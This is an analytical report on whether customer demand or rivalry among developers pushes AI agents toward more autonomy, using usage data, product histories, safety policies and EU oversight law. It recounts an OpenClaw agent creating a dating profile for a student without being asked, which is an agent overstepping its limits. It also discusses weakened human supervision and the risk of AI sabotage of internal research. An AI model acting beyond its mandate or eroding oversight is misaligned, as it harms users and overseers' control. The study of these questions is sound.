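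More experienced users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, delegated less. In a report on usage in February, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work back and forth with Claude on a task and much less likely to hand it over entirely. Chatting is different from coding, and people who signed up early may differ from those who signed up later. Still, if experience generally led people to trust AI and delegate more, one would expect some sign of it there.

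After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes when Anthropic published its study. One possible reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Another is that people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more limited work tasks.

New users alone could explain the fall. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 in every 10,000 turns by experienced users last more than 45 minutes, compared with 1 in every 10,000 by newcomers. If each group accounts for half of all turns, 10.5 in every 10,000 last that long, and the 99.9th percentile is just over 45 minutes. If more newcomers arrive and the total number of turns doubles, newcomers account for three quarters of turns, and only 5.75 in every 10,000 last that long. The 99.9th percentile is then below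 45 minutes, although nobody has changed how they work. A shift toward experienced users could have contributed to the earlier rise.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic cites evidence of a deployment overhang, meaning that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. It points to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

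As Anthropic acknowledges, these numbers measure different things. METR's five hours is the time a person would need to do the task, while the 42 minutes is the time Claude spent working. If Claude could do a five-hour job in 30 minutes, a user could push it to the limit of its ability without any turn lasting longer than that. Mistakes in METR's tests also had no real consequences, while a customer may have good reason not to leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time.

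Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that fewer interventions can go with better results, but not that customers could have intervened less without losing anything.

If the overhang is real, customers are leaving much of the available autonomy unused while developers keep building models that can work alone for longer. That counts against the view that customers are demanding more autonomy than developers supply, because customers who felt held back by the models would use all the autonomy available and ask for more. Developers may be anticipating demand, as Scherer thought corporate inventors might. But developers that mainly wanted to beat their rivals would also keep extending their models' abilities,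 whether or not customers used them.

Customers account for only part of the gap, because Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so some of the unused autonomy reflects the developer's caution.

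Some customers may also want more autonomy but have no easy way to check the results, or work for an employer that forbids it. Others may have reached the limit of what the models can do. A developer may build for this second group if they are its heaviest users, even though most customers are far from that limit.

### The prompts users tried to avoid

Permission settings are evidence of unmet demand for autonomy. Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission prompt, and many also took steps to see fewer of them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had either skipped permission checks at some point or told Claude Code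 to stop asking about a command.

These users gave Claude less autonomy than it could apparently handle, but more than the default allowed. A programmer may have no use for an agent that can work alone for five hours and still resent approving 40 commands in ten minutes. Many customers wanted fewer interruptions than they got by default, even if they weren't asking for more capable models.

They may also have lost little real control by turning off the prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Even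 so, the test suggests that approval rates are a poor measure of supervision.

Users kept more control over what Claude should do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to around ten actions. This fits with how readily users reject plans while approving nearly every permission prompt.

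Claude typically took about five actions per instruction from novices at a task and about twelve from experts. The people best able to check Claude's work therefore let it do more between check-ins, perhaps because they could describe precisely what they wanted. The study probably understates how much people delegate, because it leaves out sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

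### Automation in Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It distinguishes automation, in which the user hands over a task with little or no further input, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use of its API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The share of "directive" conversations, in which people delegate a complete task, had risen from 27% to 39%. Anthropic described this as users entrusting Claude with more autonomy.

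By February 2026 the trend had changed. Augmentation had increased slightly on Claude.ai, and Anthropic reported a sharp fall in automation on the API. Claude Code had come to account for a large share of API traffic, and people often give it further instructions as it works. The fall may therefore reflect a different mix of uses rather than a decision by businesses to take back control.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the newest edition, gives no updated overall share for automation in its main text, but it compares Claude's autonomy across products. On a scale from 1 to 5, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of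 back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one prompt in Claude Code.

Claude Code users tend to choose more capable models, but the difference was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet, its mid-range model. The company concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. People may choose Claude Code because they already intend to delegate. But if the design itself makes people delegate more, the developer partly decides how much autonomy customers use, and usage records reflect more than what customers wanted.

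### Agents inside the companies that make them

OpenAI and researchers at three American universities compared use of Codex with use of ChatGPT. Codex use grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026), though far more people still used ChatGPT. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that at organisations outside OpenAI, the share of active users who used Codex rose from almost zero in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026.

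The study measured usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Codex's share of all the output tokens from the two products varied widely in June 2026:

| Users | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 99.8% |
| Outside organisations | 63.3% |
| Individuals | 16.5% |

Token counts overstate how widely agents are used, because an agent writes far more than a chatbot. At outside organisations, Codex produced nearly two thirds of the text, though only about a sixth of active users used it. Heavy users also dominate the 99.8% figure for OpenAI. Codex accounted for just over 85% of the text generated for the average employee there, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

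According to Axios, OpenAI employees' use of agents is meant to show how people would use them if cost, access and training were no longer obstacles. If it does, the gap between employees' use and outside customers' use is demand that hasn't yet appeared in sales. But developers' rivalry over capability could produce the same usage records, and few other workers know the product as well as OpenAI's employees do.

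More people used OpenAI's Codex agent after it became easier to use. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, June 2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when the company launched a desktop app in February. That is good evidence of interest in agents, but the figures don't show how many users let the agent act without approving each step.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same research found that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input.

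This resembles Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law. If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting, a faster model can save at most the other 20%, while an agent that never had to wait would finish in a fifth of the time. That is a strong reason to want autonomy, and it would exist even if there were only one developer. However, waiting does little harm if the employee is busy with other work. Some agents may also have finished their task and be waiting for a new one. More autonomy would reduce that waiting only if the agents could choose the next task themselves.

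### A company that told its programmers to double their output

A buyer's records can show whether the employer or the worker wanted the AI, which sellers' logs usually don't show. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company paid for the tools and put no limit on their use. He and colleagues studied 802 of its programmers and 196,212 code changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

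Average output rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but it barely changed when the company announced the target. A programmer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. In their main estimate, He and colleagues found that AI had increased output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the increase reflects changes across the company that they couldn't attribute to individual programmers' use of AI. Even the 46% is uncertain, because programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

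The employer wanted AI more than some of its staff did. Of the 564 programmers with at least three months of activity, 113 never used either of the two AI tools whose logs the researchers had, although the tools cost them nothing. Some of the 113 may have left before the tools arrived. Other employers have pushed harder. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt AI, according to He and colleagues. Where people can lose their jobs for refusing, high usage is evidence of what the employer buying the tools wants, and may hide wishes like those workers expressed in surveys.

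The company's target was to increase output, not to reduce supervision, but supervision also fell. Code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

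This case illustrates Carlsmith's point about flammable tables. The buyer paid for more code, and reduced supervision came with it. The company would have faced the same shortage of reviewers even if only one developer had been selling coding tools. The chief technology officer may have worried about the company's own competitors, in which case rivalry among adopters was part of the demand.

The company had little immediate reason to reverse course, because the share of changes that programmers later had to undo didn't rise, though this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear. He and his colleagues regard the company as unusually favourable to AI, with many new projects and generous budgets, so other firms may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on their reviewers.

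### Records from outside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI choose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can't inspect their logs. Both companies benefit if customers believe that other people already trust agents. The idea of an overhang is also convenient for sellers, because it implies that customers should be using the product more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote much the same idea.

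A seller's findings are more convincing when they don't help it sell. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to report that the longest turns had become shorter or that automation had fallen on its API. Its comparison of auto mode with human testers deserves more suspicion, since it supports a decision the company had already made.

The company in He and colleagues' study supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Public software projects are another source of evidence, because anyone can see who reviewed a change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of code changes showed traces of AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes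 with them.

That difference disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors seem to be responsible for it. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed stronger signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, compared with about 50% in early 2024. Most people who used AI may have had their code reviewed about as often as before, while a few produced large amounts of code that nobody else checked. Anthropic's records also show heavy delegation by a minority. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but a few last most of an hour.

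*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in its sample of open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. Maintainers may have trusted the AI or simply been short of time.

Both studies measure whether someone checked the finished code, not whether anyone approved the agent's steps as it worked. They also can't separate customer demand from developer rivalry, especially when the people who skip review are employed by AI developers and may be racing one another.

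### What revenue growth can show

Growing revenue at AI companies in 2026 is evidence that buyers will pay more for AI, but it doesn't show how much they will pay for autonomy. Anthropic, for example, sells the same Claude Code subscription to a person who approves every command and a person who leaves it running overnight. Adding up all developers' revenue would remove the effect of customers switching between developers, but not the effect of competition among the customers themselves.

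At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per programmer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per programmer grew only by a factor of about 1.7 over the same months, so spending per code change increased more than tenfold. The company kept paying, which suggests strong demand for AI coding. But its programmers had no budgets, and the spending figures don't measure how much of the work ran unsupervised.

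Autonomy can increase revenue even if customers don't value it, because developers often charge by the token. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the kinds of output people delegated most also tended to use the most tokens. For example, a customer might pay $5 for a session in which they pick one of three approaches before Claude starts. If Claude instead tries all three by itself, the session might cost $15, although the customer may have gained only a few minutes.

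A developer that charges by usage has a reason to encourage autonomy even without competitors. Under a flat monthly subscription, it has the opposite incentive, since long unsupervised runs use more computing for the same fee.

The price people would pay to use the same model with fewer interruptions would be much better evidence. Auto mode came close to providing such a price. Until August 2026, subscribers who turned it on to avoid the prompts paid a small charge for the extra tokens its automated check used. But they could already avoid the prompts for free by skipping permission checks altogether, so compared with that option, they were paying for safety. The charge was also so small that it gives almost no indication of how much more they would have paid.

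## Case histories of product launches and company decisions

Usage and sales figures rarely show why a company built a product. Knowing whether user demand or a competitor's product came first sometimes helps, but launch dates can mislead because work on a product starts months earlier and companies often have some idea of what competitors are planning.

### Auto-GPT

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published Auto-GPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. The user gave it a role and up to five goals. The program prompted GPT-4 to split the work into smaller tasks, carried them out by searching the web or editing files, and sent the results back to GPT-4 to get the next step. Auto-GPT soon became the top trending project on GitHub, a website where programmers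 share code.

Auto-GPT's users had to install the program themselves and pay OpenAI $0.03 for every thousand tokens GPT-4 read and $0.06 for every thousand it wrote. A hypothetical 50-step run that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 500 at each step would cost $10.50, whether or not the agent finished the job. It often failed to finish because it repeated the same step endlessly or relied on information GPT-4 had made up. Avram Piltch, who reviewed it for Tom's Hardware, thought it might be too autonomous to be useful, since it didn't stop to ask what the user wanted.

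No large developer had pushed these people toward agents. OpenAI didn't launch its comparable web-browsing agent, Operator, until January 2025, nearly 22 months later. The order of events is therefore consistent with pressure from customers. But a high ranking on GitHub mostly shows interest, and GPT-4 was so new that people may just have wanted to see what it could do. Auto-GPT also got a lot of publicity when one user told an agent to destroy humanity, and that publicity can't have reflected much demand for the service.

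The long wait for Operator is also evidence against a fierce race for customers in 2023, because a developer that feared losing customers to agents would have tried to copy Auto-GPT quickly. The delay was most likely because the models weren't good enough, in which case neither customer demand nor rivalry between developers could have had much effect until the models improved.

Demand for AI agents still looked weak at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* says that people had expected 2025 to be the year of agents, but by December commentators were calling it a bust because most users were still just chatting. The newsletter argues that agents had arrived without most people noticing. Developers had trained their chat models to make plans and use tools. When OpenAI's o3 model had to analyse an image, for example, it searched the web, wrote code to zoom in and searched again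 before answering. Users had wanted better answers and got some autonomy with them, but they noticed only that chatbots could handle longer and messier tasks.

### OpenClaw and the products that followed

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had sold his software company, wanted an assistant that would do things on his computer when he sent it a message. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Steinberger built a prototype in an hour because he "was annoyed that it didn't exist". He published the program in November 2025 and eventually named it OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can manage email and control a web browser without waiting for the next prompt.

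By early February 2026, more than 145,000 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, and it had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. Steinberger gave the software away and was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers. He had no market share to defend, and he could have built the same software even if there had been only one developer of language models.

OpenClaw is better evidence of demand than Auto-GPT because its users accepted real risks. They gave it access to their email accounts and files even though security researchers had warned about malware. One of the project's maintainers said it was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. One student told his agent to explore what it could do, and later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches.

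Larger companies then brought out related products:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the first version |
| January 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Cowork, its agent for office work |
| 28 January | Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opens, and interest in OpenClaw soars |
| 14 February | Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI |
| March | Nvidia releases NemoClaw, a set of services for making OpenClaw more secure |
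| March | Anthropic releases Dispatch, which lets people start Cowork tasks from their phones |
| March | Perplexity previews Personal Computer, an agent with access to the files on a Mac |
| March | Snowflake releases Project SnowWork, an agent for office tasks |
| March | The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw |
| May | Microsoft is testing ClawPilot, based on OpenClaw, among its own staff |

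Anthropic released Cowork before most people had heard of OpenClaw, so the company probably wasn't copying it. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Cowork's launch sent more users to OpenClaw, which had far fewer restrictions. One would expect this if customers wanted more autonomy than Anthropic was offering.

In February, customer demand began to lead to rivalry between developers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted Steinberger personally, but Steinberger chose OpenAI. In a blog post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that he next wanted to "build an agent that even my mum can use", and that this would require access to the newest models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected Steinberger's work to quickly become a core part of the company's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to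 build AI agents*. OpenAI might have hired him even if it had no competitors, because he had just shown what its customers wanted. Meta's interest gave it another reason, since he might otherwise have worked for a competitor.

By March, Axios reports, excitement about OpenClaw had led companies to announce competing or complementary products, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". Huang's remark is weaker evidence of rivalry than it sounds, because Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on and benefits from their use whoever makes them. Nvidia's own product, NemoClaw, was an addition to OpenClaw. Anthropic's Dispatch is a better example of a competitive response, because it gave Cowork users something close to OpenClaw's main attraction. A company can build such a feature in weeks, but Anthropic may have planned it before OpenClaw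 became popular.

Several of these companies competed by promising safer products. Perplexity presented its product as the more secure alternative, and one marketer called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups". Rivalry may therefore have brought agents, with tighter limits, to people who would never have risked installing OpenClaw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and three months later his company was testing its own version.

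OpenClaw is the strongest evidence for customer pull because people were using it before most of the competing products existed. But it depended on models such as Claude and GPT, which competing developers had trained to act as agents. Auto-GPT had tried something similar in 2023 with a weaker model and often failed. Customers may have wanted an agent about as much then as in 2026, and the difference may have been the developers' research, some of which was driven by rivalry. Part of the excitement was also about Moltbook, where people could watch agents post about consciousness, and may have come from people who didn't want an agent for tasks such as email.

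### The delayed first Claude

The histories of Auto-GPT and OpenClaw begin with users. In others, a developer was reacting to its competitors, or trying not to provoke them.

Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the company held the model back for roughly six months because it wasn't sure that the model was safe or that it wanted to "kick off a race" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

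OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had about 100 million users two months later. Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day as GPT-4. Amodei believes Anthropic could arguably have had ChatGPT's success, and he said waiting to release Claude had "real commercial consequences".

The release of ChatGPT removed one of Anthropic's reasons for waiting to launch Claude. Launching Claude before ChatGPT came out might have started a race, but by March 2023 the race was under way and further delay would mainly have hurt Anthropic. The case also fits Fudenberg and Koh's point that restraint can persuade a rival to stop only if the rival sees it, since companies can't easily see that a competitor has decided not to launch something.

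A developer that waited six months to launch would lose six months of sales even with no competitors. A competitor adds to the loss when customers get used to its product in the meantime. Amodei didn't separate these two losses, so the commercial consequences can't be attributed to rivalry alone.

He told the story after the interviewer asked how he would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's talk of its mission was just marketing, so he had good reason to emphasise what Anthropic had lost by holding back. The company may also have needed some of the delay to make Claude reliable enough to sell. The first Claude was only a chatbot, so its history shows how a competitor can bring a release forward, but not whether competition made anyone's AI more autonomous.

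### Two agent launches on one day

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 along with "agent teams", which let a programmer run several agents in parallel on different parts of a project. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent. That week OpenAI also introduced Frontier, a platform that gives each of a company's agents its own identity, permissions and memory, and connects them to company systems such as customer records. According to Business Today, both companies were betting that businesses were ready for fleets of agents working with limited supervision.

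Two companies that release products this often will sometimes do so at the same time by chance, even if the timing looks like a race. If each makes ten notable releases a year, in ten different weeks picked at random, the chance that they share at least one week is about 91%. If they instead pick ten of 250 working days, the chance of sharing at least one day is about one in three.

Training takes months, so neither company could have trained its model in response to the other's announcement. At most, one could have moved the launch date of an agent it had nearly finished. The coincidence is therefore evidence about the timing of the launches, but very little evidence about why the companies built the agents.

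Buyers may have been the reason. Business Today also reports a survey of more than 200 Indian companies. In it, 91% said speed of deployment was the biggest factor in what they bought, and 24% were already deploying agents. If other buyers felt the same, both developers had a reason to offer agents quickly. A monopolist would have had the same reason, though it would have been less urgent. Frontier's controls over what each agent may do suggest OpenAI was selling to businesses that wanted limits on their agents.

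### How easily buyers move

A competitor's launch puts more pressure on a developer whose customers can leave. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, written in spring 2026, several business leaders said their IT departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch as the market changed. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks were planning to offer their employees a choice of models.

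The lead had also changed hands quickly. OpenAI looked unbeatable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's models overtook OpenAI's. By the following spring, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool, Claude Code, became popular, and OpenAI's Codex was catching up with Claude Code. This suggests that *s*, which in the earlier game stands for what a developer takes from its rival by offering autonomy first, could be large.

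The article doesn't show that *s* is large, because it covers switching for any reason. A bank might change models to get lower prices or fewer mistakes. Nobody in the article mentions leaving a developer because its assistant asked for permission too often.

Easy switching lets customers leave a developer over any delay, but it also lets them come back, which limits what the developer loses by being cautious. Suppose a developer delays an agent for three months of testing and loses customers worth $1 million a month. If they return when the agent is ready, the delay costs $3 million. If they have signed three-year contracts with a competitor, it costs $36 million. Anthropic overtook OpenAI with business customers about three years after missing its chance to launch first, so its loss from waiting wasn't permanent.

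Choi and colleagues pointed out that switching providers may get harder once agents have learned a company's habits. Some buyers may be avoiding commitments now for that reason.

### What the safety policies say about competitors

Companies seldom admit to lowering their standards because of a competitor. Two of them have written the possibility into their safety policies.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced new rules for models that could contribute to severe harm. It says that if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Fortune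 (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

Only a competitor's release can trigger this clause. OpenAI may have included it for fear of losing customers, but a competitor's release can also reduce how much misuse a safeguard prevents. Suppose a safeguard would stop 100 attempts at misuse, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model without one. If 90 of those attempts move to the competitor's model, OpenAI's safeguard stops only 10 while still inconveniencing honest customers. OpenAI might then relax the safeguard even if it had no fear of falling behind.

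The clause is also only indirectly connected to autonomy. The framework requires safeguards for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It lists "long-range autonomy" as a subject that needs more research, so OpenAI had no formal autonomy requirement to relax. The clause permits an adjustment, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI has made one.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The previous policy had set out which safeguards the company needed before its models reached each level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The policy's list of changes describes this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

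Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment and gave competition as a central reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What it does promise for its most capable models depends on its competitors:

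| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All its close competitors can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor can't make such a case | No promise to delay |

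The third row is inferred from the other two because the policy contains no promise for that situation. Competition is also likely to be most dangerous there. Anthropic would wait if it were far enough ahead but won't promise to otherwise. This reasoning doesn't involve customers, and it is as close to a written statement of developer rivalry as one could expect from a company.

However, Anthropic wrote in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". It was preparing for competitors that might ignore safety, not reporting that they had forced it to drop a particular safeguard. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply without competitors. It said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous level. It also said some of the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to keep out the most capable governments'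 hackers, might be impossible for any single company. A lone developer that couldn't provide those safeguards would still have to choose between stopping indefinitely and changing its policy.

The old pledge was also not quite as firm as it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change, notes that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed interim measures if the company couldn't immediately introduce one set of safeguards. The post accepts that Anthropic let people think it had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally.

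By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to. Anthropic (2026) describes an earlier version of this addition as a clarification that didn't change the policy's substance. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later that summer, so neither company's policy rules out stopping while competitors continue.

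Competition had at first worked in the policy's favour. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version in 2023. It also says it introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons unilaterally in May 2025, at a reasonable cost. Developers seem to have been able to act cautiously while the burden was small. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels where it expected caution to become much more burdensome, so the case is better evidence of the company's fears about competition than of the effects competition had already had.

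### Agents that do the developers' own research

The AI systems that a company uses internally can become more autonomous without demand from outside customers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Anthropic said the same month that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting a high figure because it sells Claude.

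Competition to build more capable AI would explain the trend well, and a public target can impress investors and recruits even if the company misses it. But AI researchers are expensive, and any company, with or without rivals, would like to get more work out of them.

An invented example shows where the two motives lead to different decisions. Suppose an agent can do a research task that would take $2,000 of staff time. If the computing costs $700, using the agent saves a developer $1,300, so the developer would use it with or without competitors. If the computing costs $5,000 but the agent finishes a week sooner, which brings $1,000 in earlier sales, a developer without competitors would lose $2,000 by using it. A developer in a race would gain $2,000 if finishing first also kept $4,000 of business or investment from going to a competitor.

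Heavy use of agents on tasks where they cost more than people would therefore suggest rivalry, or at least that developers value speed very highly. Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't measure cost. Business Today reports that OpenAI's engineers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and manage its deployment, and that they were "blown away" by how much it sped up its own development. This account doesn't settle whether rivalry was the cause, because engineers at a company without competitors would also have been pleased with the speedup.

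Staffing is also a poor guide to whether a company uses agents to save money or to race its rivals. Cutting research staff as agents took over would look like saving money, but keeping them all and doing more research would not necessarily be a sign of racing. Businesses normally buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so a developer with no rivals might also keep its researchers and have them do more.

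The risks that developers accept may be more informative. Anthropic's February policy warns that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress so much that other dangers, such as help with weapons, develop very quickly. It also lists sabotage by AI systems that AI companies use internally as a threat. A company that believes this and automates its research anyway must expect a large benefit. Saving on salaries probably isn't enough to explain the decision, but the benefit could be earlier profits or scientific discoveries, which a developer without rivals would also want.

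Anthropic has had trouble deciding how to measure what its agents contribute. It had planned stricter safeguards for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and it revised its definition of that threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other causes were slowing it enough to hold overall progress steady. In that case, developers could need more and more agents just to maintain their pace, which would look like an intensifying race from outside.

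### Users who objected, and agents that came late

In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows at Microsoft, wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", an operating system in which AI agents do things for the user. Hundreds of people replied, most of them angrily. Many wanted Microsoft to fix existing faults before adding more AI, and Davuluri acknowledged that the company had work to do on everyday usability. If customers were the main source of pressure toward autonomy, one would expect them to welcome it when a developer offered it.

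Windows runs on most of the world's personal computers, and most of its users can't easily switch, so Microsoft had less to fear from rival operating systems than AI developers have from each other. Its users weren't asking for agents either, yet Microsoft was building them. Rivalry with other AI companies for investors and prestige would explain this. So would demand from business customers, the audience for the Microsoft conference that Davuluri's post was promoting. An employer might want agents on its staff's computers even if the staff didn't.

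The replies are poor evidence of what Windows users in general wanted, since contented people rarely answer a company's posts. Some who replied may have objected more to Microsoft choosing for them than to agents. OpenClaw, an agent that users install themselves and can remove, appeared in the same month, and within weeks many people were willingly giving it full access to their computers. A vendor that builds agents into an operating system may meet resistance even from people who would have installed one themselves.

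In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Meta had tried to hire Steinberger and had bought Moltbook, so it was interested in agents and had reason to worry about competitors. If he was right, the models' abilities limited how much autonomy customer demand and competition could produce, as they had in Auto-GPT's time. But he may have been describing Meta's own difficulties, since Anthropic's staff were relying heavily on agents by August.

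## Measures that act on customers

Governments could slow the trend toward autonomy without regulating AI developers by giving buyers reasons to keep supervising the systems they use. They could require supervision, or make buyers pay for more of the damage when an unsupervised agent makes a mistake. Products that save people time without acting alone might also reduce demand for autonomy.

These measures suit a situation where customer demand is the main pressure toward AI autonomy. They would also weaken developers' rivalry for customers, since that depends on what customers want, but not their rivalry to build more capable systems.

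### Duties to keep a person in charge

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for recruitment, credit checks, education and policing. Developers will have to design these systems to make that oversight effective. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight must fit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting, and the person overseeing the system must be able to override or stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every step. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

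Buyers also have duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use. Buyers who would have skipped supervision to save money will therefore have to pay for some.

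These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to launch early. An ordinary coding assistant isn't on the high-risk list, so most of the usage evidence about autonomy comes from products that these duties won't cover.

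In November, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for highly autonomous AI, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Their advice is not binding.

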